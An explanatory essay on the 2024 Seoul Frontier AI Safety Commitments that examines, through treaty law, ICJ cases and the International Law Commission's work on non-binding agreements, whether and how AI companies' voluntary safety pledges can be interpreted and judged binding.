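# Judging AI industry pledges by the rules for treaties and non-binding international agreements

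## The Seoul Commitments and the law of international promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them, with sixteen companies taking part, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The text names no court to hear complaints and no penalty for breaking a commitment. States have made similar non-binding promises to each other for more than a century, alongside legally binding treaties. International lawyers therefore have long experience in working out what a promise means, whether a state has kept it and what follows if it has not. Some of their methods may also apply to promises by companies.

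### What the companies promised

The Seoul meeting was the second international summit on AI safety, after one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, treats the companies' commitments as the most significant result of Seoul and traces them to policies that three of the signatories already had. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in advanced models, identifies these as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each is a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it identifies and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The other thirteen signatories promised at Seoul to write their own. The UK government's press release announcing the text, *Historic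 first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), also places the commitments in a line of earlier pledges: the Bletchley agreements, the voluntary commitments that companies had given the US government, and the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct.

Nine of the original sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia and Magic, both American, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai. In June 2026 the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024),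 showed no later change.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the short full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories undertake to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to demonstrate how they have done so by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks. "Frontier" here covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes.

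| Outcome | Paragraph | What each company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | Assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and monitor whether a model has crossed one or is close to it |
| | III | Explain how it will find and apply measures that keep risk within the thresholds |
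| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Adhere to paragraphs I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources |
| 3. Transparency | VII | Be open with the public about how it is carrying out paragraphs I to VI, with exceptions for information that would increase risk and for some commercial secrets |
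| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework |

A threshold is the level at which a company says a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Each company sets its own thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate. According to a note to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. In paragraph IV, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The UK government put this pledge near the top of its press release.

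The signatories promised to publish their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Because the science is still developing, their approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve in the future". If a company's approach changes, it will publish an update with its reasons. Separately from the eight paragraphs, the companies affirm a list of current best practices, ranging from red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do harm, to find its weaknesses) to tools that help users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

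Some of the people the government quoted in its press release treated the text as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

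### Treaties and the duty to keep them

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. This is close to the definition in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for making, reading and ending treaties and took effect in 1980. An agreement that meets the definition is a treaty whether it is called a convention, a protocol or a pact. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies rules of international law, prepared the draft Convention. According to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a guide to international trade instruments, the Convention codifies custom that already bound states. Custom is the practice that states follow because they regard it as law.

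A state must consent to a treaty to become a party to it. Sometimes a signature is enough, but many treaties also require ratification, a formal act that confirms the state's consent to be bound. A government may need its legislature's approval before ratifying. In the United States, the Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present.

Article 26 of the Convention makes a treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith, which means honestly, reasonably and without defeating its purpose. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Article 27 bars a party from using its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform. A state that breaks a treaty is legally responsible and may owe reparation. The injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts permitted as a way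 to press the other state to comply. Treaties, like statutes and regulations, are hard law, the usual name for legally binding rules.

The Seoul Commitments are not a treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Companies made them, and Article 1 limits the Convention to treaties between states, so anyone who wants to apply its rules to a company has to argue for doing so.

### Why states make promises that do not bind them

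"Soft law" means written commitments or standards that are meant to guide conduct without being legally binding. The term can mislead because many writers stretch it to cover any weak obligation, whether the weakness lies in its legal status, its vague wording or the lack of enforcement. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), the American law professors Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway therefore prefer to speak of non-binding agreements. A non-binding agreement, as they define it, may be precise and demanding, and lacks only the force of international law.

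Some of the best-known international texts of the last century are non-binding. In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill declared their aims for the post-war world. The Helsinki Accords of 1975 eased tension between the Cold War blocs and became a rallying point for dissidents in the Soviet Union and its satellites. A single document can also contain both binding and non-binding commitments. In the Paris Agreement on climate change, negotiators marked a pledge to cut emissions as non-binding by writing "should" instead of "shall". Non-binding promises can also last. Early in the twentieth century William Howard Taft, then the US Secretary of War, defended an agreement on jurisdiction in the cities at either end of the Panama Canal as temporary and "revocable at will", but later administrations continued to observe it.

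The reasons for choosing this form have not changed much. Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) lists the desire to avoid a formal and visible national pledge, to avoid the political obstacles to ratification, to settle matters quickly and quietly, and to remain free to modify or even renounce a deal. Ratification is an especially large obstacle in the United States. When members of Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

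Officials interviewed by Bradley and colleagues gave more everyday reasons for using non-binding agreements. One at the Federal Trade Commission described a review process that amounts to an exchange of emails with the State Department. Another, at the Environmental Protection Agency, liked non-binding texts because the agency would not have to continue if its funding fell through. An antitrust official called them "trust-building exercises" with countries the department did not yet know well. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a set of slides for the Council of Europe, adds that they may be better suited to areas of fast-moving technology. The Seoul signatories gave a similar reason for letting their approaches evolve.

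A state that makes a non-binding promise gives up credibility, because the other side can infer less about its future behavior from a promise that is easy to make and easy to leave. When George W. Bush proposed a non-binding deal on weapons reductions to Vladimir Putin in the early 2000s, Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to make sure that the United States was firmly committed. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise preferred binding agreements for sharing information, because they put greater emphasis on the commitment.

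### How common non-binding agreements have become

Until recently nobody could say how many such agreements the United States had made. No general rule required the government to publish them or collect them in one place, and the first law to require reporting, which Congress passed in December 2022, covers only some of them. Bradley and colleagues therefore built two databases. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués, which leaders and ministers issue after meeting. The other holds more than 2,400 formal agreements, which were much harder to get. To obtain them, the three professors searched agency websites, filed twenty-three freedom of information requests and sued three departments.

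The formal agreements came from thirty-four agencies. The Department of Defense made the most (540), followed by the Department of Energy (318), while the Postal Service made three. More than half provide for cooperation between regulators, and about as many provide for exchanging information. Their wording can be hard to tell from that of treaties. The State Department advises against using "will" and "shall" in non-binding texts, but 69 per cent of the agreements use "will" and 45 per cent use "shall". About 65 per cent contain a clause on termination or withdrawal, even though a party may legally ignore a non-binding agreement.

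Binding agreements have meanwhile become rarer. Bill Clinton's administration sent about 23 treaties a year to the Senate, and Barack Obama's sent about five. Executive agreements, which bind the country but do not need the Senate's two-thirds vote, fell from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. From 1989 to 2016, the period for which the professors could compare the two kinds, the non-binding agreements in their databases were beginning to outnumber the binding ones.

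There is good evidence that this rise is real, but weaker evidence about its size. Older records are patchier and less often digital, so a search of this kind misses more of the older agreements, which may explain part of the apparent growth. On the other hand, the count of binding agreements includes all those reported to Congress, while the count of non-binding ones is certainly too low. The Defense Department alone had identified six thousand potentially relevant documents and handed over only several hundred. Nearly all the officials interviewed said that their agencies relied on non-binding agreements more than before. Most of the foreign officials and scholars whom the professors surveyed also reported an increase, though the Dutch respondent had seen none. The Mexican respondent said that 70 per cent of the agreements that reach the foreign ministry for review are now non-binding.

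The International Law Commission's *Non-legally binding international agreements* records that the Commission added the subject to its programme of work only in 2023. In June 2026, Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee.

### Judging a promise without a court

People already judge whether AI companies keep their promises. Computer Weekly relayed a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release had not yet done so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes eight of the twenty Seoul signatories as having failed to honour their commitment to publish a safety framework. Where a company has published one, compliance can be harder to judge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored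 twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found commitments so vague that it is difficult to determine whether the companies have kept them. With such wording and no agreed way of reading it, people's verdicts will tend to depend on whether they already trust the company.

Whether a company kept its pledge matters even without a court or a penalty, since much international law works without either. Bradley and colleagues point out that compliance with treaties, too, often rests on self-interest, reciprocity, reputation and informal sanctions, although they add that states tend to regard binding obligations as harder to abandon. All of those pressures depend on somebody being able to judge, with reasons that others can check, whether a party kept its promise. The difficulty is finding a method that does not simply reproduce the judge's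 opinion of the company.

Anyone applying international lawyers' methods to a company's pledge has to decide first whether rules made for states can apply to companies at all, and then whether the pledge is legally binding. The next steps are to interpret its words in good faith and to examine later conduct, which may show what the parties thought they had promised. If the company has departed from the pledge, changed circumstances might excuse it. If they don't, the remaining questions are what the breach amounts to and what consequences can follow. A longer-term question is whether non-binding commitments tend to become law, stay as they are or fall away.

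## Can rules made for states be applied to companies?

The rules on treaties do not legally apply to a company's pledge. Someone judging the pledge might still borrow the methods behind those rules, but whether that makes sense depends on what each rule is for. Some rules exist because states are sovereign and have no government above them. Others deal with problems that any written promise can raise, such as ambiguous wording.

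### The case against the comparison

The Vienna Convention covers only states, so governments negotiated a second convention, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention* (1986), to set similar rules for treaties made by international organizations. Nobody has written a third for companies, which are much less like states than organizations that states create and run.

The International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides legal disputes between states, considered the status of a company's agreement in a case about Iranian oil. In 1933 Iran signed a concession, a contract giving rights over its oil, with a British firm later known as the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, and Britain took the company's case to the Court. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties, so Britain argued that the concession was both a contract with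 the company and a treaty between the two governments. The history gave this argument some support. Britain had complained to the League of Nations when Iran cancelled an earlier concession, the League had helped bring about the new one, and the League's Council had placed it in its records.

In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952), the International Court of Justice called Iran's oil concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to it, and neither government could claim anything from the other under it. The League of Nations' help and record-keeping did not change this. The Court voted nine to five against jurisdiction (summary, *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)*, 1952). Judge Levi Carneiro dissented, objecting to treating the dispute as strictly private. He thought the contract had "international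 significance" (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Levi Carneiro*, 1952).

The parallel with Seoul is fairly close because two governments announced the companies' commitments at a summit, and one of them keeps the text on its website. Under the Court's reasoning, such official sponsorship does not make a company's promise a treaty. But the Court decided only whether it could hear the case. It did not rule on whether Iran had broken the contract or how a judge should interpret one.

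The International Law Commission's work on non-binding agreements also leaves out companies. Mathias Forteau, the member who leads that work, proposed in his *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2024) to exclude agreements with or between private parties, as well as ordinary international contracts. In 2026 the drafting committee had to decide which public bodies to cover besides central governments. It took its wording partly from a UN convention on state immunity but dropped the phrase "other entities" because, as its chair told the Commission in June, readers could take it to include private ones. The definition that the Commission then provisionally adopted, reproduced in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026), covers governments, their agencies and their territorial units, so it can include a town-twinning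 agreement but not a pledge by Google. Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the Commission, had likewise treated it as a condition that participants be "subjects of international law", meaning bodies with their own rights and duties under that law.

These exclusions define the scope of the Commission's study. They are weaker evidence about whether its methods would work elsewhere, because the committee's stated reason was that private entities lay outside the topic. It did not find that a company's promise must be interpreted differently.

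Another objection is that judging companies by the rules for treaties could give them some of the status of sovereign states and make voluntary promises look like a natural substitute for regulation. States depend on promises to each other because no legislature has authority over them, whereas a government that finds a company's pledge inadequate can pass a statute. This is a good reason not to give companies the privileges that states enjoy, but it does not justify judging their promises less carefully, because a well-supported finding that a company broke its word is useful to anyone who wants to argue for a statute.

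### Why the methods can travel

Article 3 of the Vienna Convention (UNHCR copy) preserves the legal force of certain agreements that the Convention does not cover, including those between states and other subjects of international law. It also lets the Convention's rules apply to those agreements where they would apply even without the Convention. Most lawyers would not count a company as a subject of international law in this sense, so Article 3 does not cover the Seoul Commitments. It does show that a rule can be sound for texts outside the treaty that codifies it.

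Courts have gone further with the rules on interpretation, using them as guidance for texts that are not treaties. In 2008 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia complied with international law. The Court had to interpret the 1999 Security Council resolution that had put Kosovo under UN administration. A resolution is not a treaty. The Council adopts it by vote, and it can bind states that had no part in writing it. In *Accordance with International Law of the Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010), the Court used the Vienna Convention's rules as guidance and added material suited to a resolution: what Council members had said when adopting it, other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN bodies and the states affected. The judges also considered whom the Council had meant to bind,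 since it sometimes makes demands of groups that are not states.

The Court had done something similar in the Iranian case, where it refused to treat a company's contract as a treaty but adapted the rules for reading treaties to a text written by one party. The text was the declaration in which Iran accepted the Court's jurisdiction, which the Court had to interpret before it turned to the concession. Britain argued that a legal text should be read so that every word has a purpose. The Court replied that this was generally right for treaties, but that Iran had drafted the declaration alone and with unusual caution, and might have included unnecessary words. It looked for a "natural and reasonable" reading that respected Iran's intention, and accepted an Iranian law of 1931 as evidence of that intention.

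AI companies also write their safety frameworks by themselves, so the second half of that judgment is more useful here. But the Court gave weight to Iran's intention partly because it has no power over a state that has not agreed to its jurisdiction. A company that has made a public promise about safety has no comparable claim to the benefit of the doubt. In contract cases, courts often do the opposite and interpret ambiguous text against whoever drafted it.

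In *Texaco v Libya* (1977), an arbitrator applied international principles directly to companies' agreements with a state. Libya had nationalised the oil concessions of two American companies, and the dispute went to arbitration under the contracts, though Libya refused to take part. The sole arbitrator, the French lawyer René-Jean Dupuy, accepted that the concessions were not treaties and that the companies were not states. But he held that international law governed the contracts, and that the companies had a limited capacity to rely on it to enforce their rights. He decided that Libya was bound by the contracts and should resume performing them.

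The award is weaker support than it first appears. The concessions referred to principles of international law, whereas the Seoul signatories chose no governing law. Dupuy was also holding a state to a promise it had made to companies, while a critic of an AI company wants to hold the company to its own promise. The borrowed principles did not produce uniform results either. In two other Libyan oil cases with the same governing-law clause, arbitrators awarded damages but did not order Libya to restore the concessions. *Texaco* does establish that a lawyer can apply a principle such as *pacta sunt servanda* to an agreement with a company without treating the company as a state.

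Governments have long addressed soft law to companies. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, first issued its guidelines for multinational enterprises in 1976, and they now come with a complaint procedure. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights followed in 2011. In both, governments set out what they expect of companies, while at Seoul the companies made the promises. Whether a text written by companies counts as soft law is partly a matter of definition. In *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, Rochel (2022) sorted 41 sets of AI guidelines from companies, states, charities and others, and found that the answer depended on the reader's theory of international law. Rochel also suspects that some organisations use the label to give their ethical statements a legal veneer. The Seoul Commitments are soft law in the broad sense, but that doesn't settle which rules suit them.

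### Contract, advertising and corporate codes

Other bodies of law and practice already cover companies' promises, so it is fair to ask why anyone should turn to the rules for treaties instead.

Contract law is the obvious candidate for judging company pledges, since courts have used it for centuries to interpret commercial promises by asking what a reasonable person would have understood by the words. But a contract needs parties, and in English law each side must normally give something in return. A promise made to the public at large can sometimes meet these requirements. In 1892 the Court of Appeal in London held the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company to an advertisement offering £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, because Mrs Carlill had accepted the offer by using the smoke ball. The Seoul Commitments require nothing from the public, so members of the public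 have no way to accept them.

Treating the pledge as advertising avoids that difficulty, because a regulator can ask whether a statement misled its readers without looking for an agreement. If a company claims to have safeguards that it lacks, consumer law may offer a remedy. Broken promises are harder to address this way. A company may have meant its pledge in May 2024 and changed its mind two years later, in which case the original statement was not false. Advertising law also mainly protects customers, while a dangerous model might harm people who never bought anything. Finally, the law tends to excuse vague boasts on the ground that nobody relies on them, so a company would reduce its legal risk by making its promises less clear.

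A safety framework most closely resembles a corporate code of conduct. The company writes it, supervises its own compliance and revises it when it likes. But in the Seoul Commitments, companies made promises about what their frameworks would contain and how they would treat them. Anyone who treats both the commitments and the frameworks as corporate codes will see a revised framework as the company's own business, and may never ask whether it still meets the commitments made at Seoul.

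A judge of pledges should use each of these models where it fits. International lawyers have more practice with promises that no court will enforce, such as those made in Seoul. The traditions also overlap. Some members of the Commission's drafting committee turned to contract law to help work out what the participants in an agreement intended. Whether companies resemble states matters to the verdict only when treaty and contract methods lead to different readings of a pledge, and a judge should then say so and defend the choice.

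### Who received the promise

The signatories at Seoul "undertake" to do various things but don't say to whom. Who the pledges were made to affects whose understanding of the wording should count and who, if anyone, can release a company from its pledge.

The promises may have been made to the two host governments, which organised the summit and announced the text. But the commitments give a role to each company's home government, and only two of the twenty signatories, Naver and Samsung, come from a host country. The Iranian case also suggests that a government doesn't become the recipient of a promise just by taking part in the process and approving the result. Britain did both in the League's proceedings in 1933, but the Court found that Iran had promised Britain only to negotiate with the company, and had promised it nothing about the concession.

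The companies might instead have made their promises to each other. Each has some interest in its rivals' restraint, and they put their names to a common text. But no company's duties depend on what another does, and each sets its own thresholds. Forteau's report does not count a combination of separate commitments as an agreement unless they form a single consensual text. The Seoul commitments fall somewhere near that line, since they are twenty separate promises in one document.

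The best reading of the wording is that each company made a parallel promise to the public and an additional, narrower one to governments about information. The companies said they would publish their frameworks, be open about how they were carrying them out and explain what part outsiders play. They also said they would give "trusted actors", including their home governments, some details too sensitive to publish.

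If the pledges are made to the public, a minister's silence cannot excuse a company, and the signatories cannot relax the commitments by agreeing among themselves, even though they might all want to. The words should mean what a reasonably informed outsider would have taken them to mean. The drawback is that the public cannot negotiate, accept a revision, or complain as a single party. In practice, researchers and journalists judge the companies without having been appointed to do so.

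### What carries over

Anyone judging a company's pledge can use the methods that apply to written promises in general, but should not use the rules that depend on statehood.

| Rule or method | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading words in context and in light of their purpose | Yes | Courts already adapt this method to texts that are not treaties |
| Good faith | Yes, as a standard of judgment | Any promise loses its value if its maker may read it dishonestly |
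| Later conduct as evidence of meaning | Yes, with caution | One company's conduct mainly shows how that company understood its own promise |
| Tests for excuses, such as changed circumstances | Yes, as questions to put to the company | They help to separate a real obstacle from a change of preference |
| The ban on using domestic law as an excuse | No | A state can change its own law, but a company has to obey it |
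| State responsibility, including reparation and countermeasures | No | These are legal consequences of a state's wrongful act |
| Sovereign equality, and the old habit of resolving doubts in favour of a state's freedom | No | A company is subject to government and has no sovereignty to protect |

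## How to decide whether a pledge is legally binding

A state can take on a legal obligation by agreement with others or by a public declaration of its own, and each has its own test. The Seoul Commitments look a little like both, since twenty companies made separate promises in a shared text.

Companies cannot make treaties, so the two tests can show only whether the Seoul text would bind its signatories under international law if they were states. An arbitral tribunal once took this approach with two Canadian provinces, Newfoundland and Nova Scotia, which disagreed over whether they had already settled their offshore boundary. The terms of the arbitration required the tribunal to apply international law as if the provinces were states. According to *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025), the tribunal asked whether the provinces had intended to be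 bound under international law, and it considered the documentary record as a whole before finding no binding agreement.

### The Commission's test for agreements

The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that on 5 June 2026 the Commission provisionally adopted two draft conclusions, numbered 4 and 5, on how to tell binding agreements from non-binding ones. Santalova reproduces the wording, which amounts to a short procedure:

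1. Look for a common intention. An agreement is legally binding only if the participants intended to be legally bound.
2. Check whether the participants stated that intention. If the agreement expressly indicates that it is not legally binding under international law, this is "normally sufficient" to identify what they intended.
3. If they stated nothing, weigh all the relevant elements as a whole.

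A judge must assess each document individually, so they cannot treat a whole class of documents, such as memoranda of understanding, as non-binding because of their title.

Forteau first proposed to the International Law Commission that an express statement by all the parties that an agreement is or is not binding should be sufficient. The Commission settled on "normally sufficient" after some members feared that the original wording would let governments freely disclaim obligations that the rest of the text plainly created. For instance, an agreement might contain both a disclaimer and a clause sending disputes to a tribunal, especially since people without legal training often draft these texts. Members also disagreed about whether a disclaimer should create a presumption that the agreement is not binding. The drafting committee decided that the official commentary would explain why it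 does not. The lack of a disclaimer does not show that an agreement is binding, either.

A common intention can be hard to find when an agreement has many participants. The drafting committee noticed that some may join after the others have negotiated it, and may not share their intention. Four of the twenty Seoul signatories joined almost nine months after the rest.

As of the final report of its 2026 session, issued on 14 September, the International Law Commission had not settled which elements count at the third step. The adopted text has a blank where it will refer to them. Forteau is due to propose a list in 2027, which Santalova expects to be indicative, not exhaustive. Members of the drafting committee did mention two elements that matter: the circumstances in which the participants adopted the text and their conduct afterwards. Any other guidance has to come from decided cases.

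The Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation apply only to treaties, so a judge cannot rely on them directly to decide whether a document is a treaty. Forteau observes that courts have therefore developed a separate approach to this question.

### How courts have told the difference

The International Court of Justice has changed how it decides whether a document is legally binding. In the 1970s it looked mainly at the document's terms and the circumstances of its drafting. After a period in which it did not explain its method, it adopted a broader test in 2018, in a case about Bolivia's access to the sea. Forteau regards this test as reconciling the earlier ones. The words, the subject matter and the conditions of the negotiations must show an intention to be legally bound, and where the words don't settle the matter, the Court examines all the evidence objectively. Draft conclusion 4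 closely resembles this test. The distinction between binding and non-binding agreements still causes disputes and, according to Santalova, became an issue in 2026 in an arbitration between Rwanda and the United Kingdom over their asylum partnership.

The older approach comes from a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the seabed of the Aegean. In May 1975 their prime ministers met in Brussels and issued an unsigned joint communiqué to the press, recording their decision that the International Court of Justice should resolve the dispute. When Greece went to the Court alone, Turkey denied that it had agreed to let one side do so. In its 1978 judgment the Court accepted that a press communiqué can be a binding agreement. It then studied the diplomatic exchanges before the meeting, in which Turkey had spoken of a joint submission, and concluded that the leaders had not committed their countries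 to accept a case brought by one side. Forteau counts the communiqué among the non-binding texts, but the Court ruled out only the commitment on which Greece relied.

Signed minutes of a meeting can be legally binding. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed minutes of talks in Doha about islands and a sea boundary that both countries claimed. The minutes provided for Saudi mediation to continue until the following May, after which the parties could take the matter to the International Court of Justice. Bahrain's minister later said he had meant to sign only a record of a political understanding. In 1994 the Court held that the minutes were binding because they listed commitments to which both governments had consented. It did "not find it necessary" to ask what either minister might have intended. Forteau takes this to exclude intentions announced afterwards, but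 not those that existed when the ministers signed.

In 2009, Kenya and Somalia signed a memorandum of understanding, a title governments often give to texts they do not want to be binding. Each country agreed not to object to the other's submissions to the UN commission that makes recommendations on the outer limits of the continental shelf. The International Court of Justice found in 2017 that the memorandum was a treaty. It contained a clause bringing it into force on signature, and Kenya had registered it with the United Nations, as the UN Charter requires for treaties. Somalia waited almost five years before protesting the registration.

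Even documents that look like treaties have turned out not to be legally binding. In 2002 China and the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed a Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea. It had a preamble and foreign ministers' signatures, and its "Parties" undertook to resolve their disputes peacefully. When the Philippines began an arbitration against China, China argued that the declaration had committed both countries to negotiate instead. The tribunal rejected this in its 2015 award on jurisdiction because much of the declaration restated existing obligations, and officials on several sides, including China's, had described it as a political document. China also relied on joint statements that used the word "agree", but the tribunal gave the word little weight because the language around it was "political and aspirational in nature".

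In the most recent of these cases, the International Court of Justice (2025) found by fourteen votes to one that a document titled "Convention" was "not a treaty having the force of law". Gabon and Equatorial Guinea both claim several small islands, and Gabon relied on the document, which dated from 1974 and purported to settle the matter. Gabon had only copies of it, and for nearly thirty years neither government had acted as though the boundary was settled. Fietta's *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*, a law firm's summary, quotes the Court's rule that "intention of the parties to be legally bound is necessary" for a treaty. Some members of the Commission urged caution in applying the judgment more widely, because the central issue was whether the document was a treaty or only a draft of one. The Seoul text differs in that nobody doubts it was finished.

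A document's title evidently matters little in these decisions. Clauses that make sense only in a binding text, such as one setting the date of entry into force, matter more. What the participants told each other during the negotiations can decide the case, but a participant's private reservations carry almost no weight. The Court's rulings on later acts are in some tension. In Qatar's case it held that registration and similar steps could not override the document's actual terms, yet in Kenya's it relied on registration. The two rulings are compatible if later acts can confirm what the words suggest but cannot contradict them.

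A sceptic would add that the first four cases were about whether a tribunal could hear a dispute, and that in three of them the tribunal went on to hear it. Judges who want to decide the substance of a case have some room to find the intention that lets them do so. This is a reason to rely more on the factors the decisions agree on than on any single result.

### The Seoul text as an agreement

The Seoul Commitments contain no clause denying that they are legally binding. The nearest thing is in the opening sentence, where the companies undertake to act "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments". Taken literally, "voluntary" does little to show that the commitments are non-binding, because states also enter treaties voluntarily. The word could mean only that the companies chose to make the promises.

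A European case suggests that courts will read more into the word "voluntary". France challenged guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the European Commission had agreed with the United States, arguing that they amounted to an international agreement. According to their text, the regulators intended to apply the guidelines "on a voluntary basis". The EU's highest court ruled in 2004 that the parties' intention was in principle the decisive test, and that this wording showed they had not meant to make legally binding commitments. Forteau notes that the history of the negotiations confirmed this. In technology policy, too, people usually call a commitment voluntary to distinguish it from one that the law imposes. The Seoul wording still falls short of the express statement that draft conclusion 5 describes, because it does not mention legal force. A judge should therefore go on to the third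 step and treat "voluntary" as strong evidence there.

The verbs are the best evidence that the companies' promises are legally binding. In a 2007 judgment on the Genocide Convention, the International Court of Justice said that "undertake" ordinarily means to give a formal promise or accept an obligation, and that treaties regularly use the word in that sense. If states had written that they "undertake" to do something and "commit" not to do something else, a lawyer would take the possibility of a treaty seriously. But the parties to the South China Sea declaration also used "undertake", and the declaration did not bind them. These verbs show that the companies were making promises rather than just expressing hopes, but not that the promises were legally binding. "Will", which introduces most of the numbered paragraphs, is weaker evidence still, because American agencies commonly use it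 in non-binding agreements too.

It is tempting to add up everything the text lacks and treat the total as proof. Most of these absences are weak evidence:

- **Signature.** The text refers to "the undersigned organisations", but the published version has only a list of names. A signature would have helped to show consent. Its absence is not decisive, since the Court was prepared to consider an unsigned communiqué in the Aegean case.
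- **Registration.** Only treaties and international agreements made by UN members fall under the Charter's duty to register. A company could not have registered the Seoul Commitments however firmly it meant them, so the lack of registration shows nothing about its intention.
- **A dispute clause.** Many binding treaties have none. A clause sending complaints to a court or arbitrator would have pointed strongly towards legal force, but leaving one out points only weakly the other way.
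- **A clause on entry into force.** This absence deserves slightly more weight, given the Court's reasoning about Kenya and Somalia. The Seoul text has a deadline for publishing safety frameworks but no moment at which obligations begin.

The companies' freedom to change their approaches over time fits a non-binding text only slightly better than a binding one. That freedom covers how a company meets the three outcomes, not whether it meets them, and a party legally bound to achieve a result may well be free to change its methods.

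The circumstances, like the word "voluntary", suggest that the text was not legally binding. The British government's press release presented it as one of a series of voluntary pledges. In the same release, Bengio and Hendrycks both looked ahead to regulation, which would have been odd if the text already bound the companies. This evidence shows what an informed outsider would have understood at the time, though it does not prove what each company intended.

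A single provision can be binding even if the rest of the text is not. Santalova mentions two regional codes of conduct against piracy, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code, each of which is expressly non-binding except for one provision. Forteau had written that a binding provision automatically turns the whole agreement into a treaty, but after members raised these examples, he said that the commentary would deal with such exceptional cases. In both codes, the drafters marked the exception. The Seoul text has no such marking. The obvious candidate for an exception is paragraph IV, the pledge not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky, but it falls under the same opening reference to "voluntary commitments" as everything else.

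As an agreement, then, the Seoul text would not be legally binding even if states had made it.

### The Seoul text as a set of declarations

The second route does not require an agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part. During 1974, the French president and his ministers announced in a communiqué, at a press conference, before the UN General Assembly and in interviews that the tests planned for that summer would be the last above ground. The Court held in the *Nuclear Tests* cases that these statements had created a legal obligation. It reasoned that a state is bound by a public undertaking if it intends to be bound, even if nobody accepts the undertaking, replies to it or gives anything in return. Since France now had to stop testing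 in the atmosphere, the Court concluded by nine votes to six that it had nothing left to decide.

The Nuclear Tests decision is the closest analogy in this field to an AI company making a safety promise to the world. Under its reasoning, a promise needs neither a signature nor a second party, so several of the obstacles that prevent the Seoul text from counting as an agreement do not apply. The decision is contested. No French official had said that France was accepting a legal obligation, and the Court inferred the intention from the officials' statements and the circumstances. Critics have argued that the judges found a binding promise because it spared them from ruling on whether the tests were lawful.

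A chamber of the Court limited this rule in 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist in 1975 that his government would comply with the decision of an African mediation commission even if it put the frontier through Bamako, his own capital. The chamber refused to treat this statement as binding. It explained that France, in the 1974 case, had had no practical way of accepting an obligation towards the whole world except by declaring it. But Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an ordinary agreement with each other, and had not. The chamber also called for particular caution with declarations that are not directed to a specific recipient.

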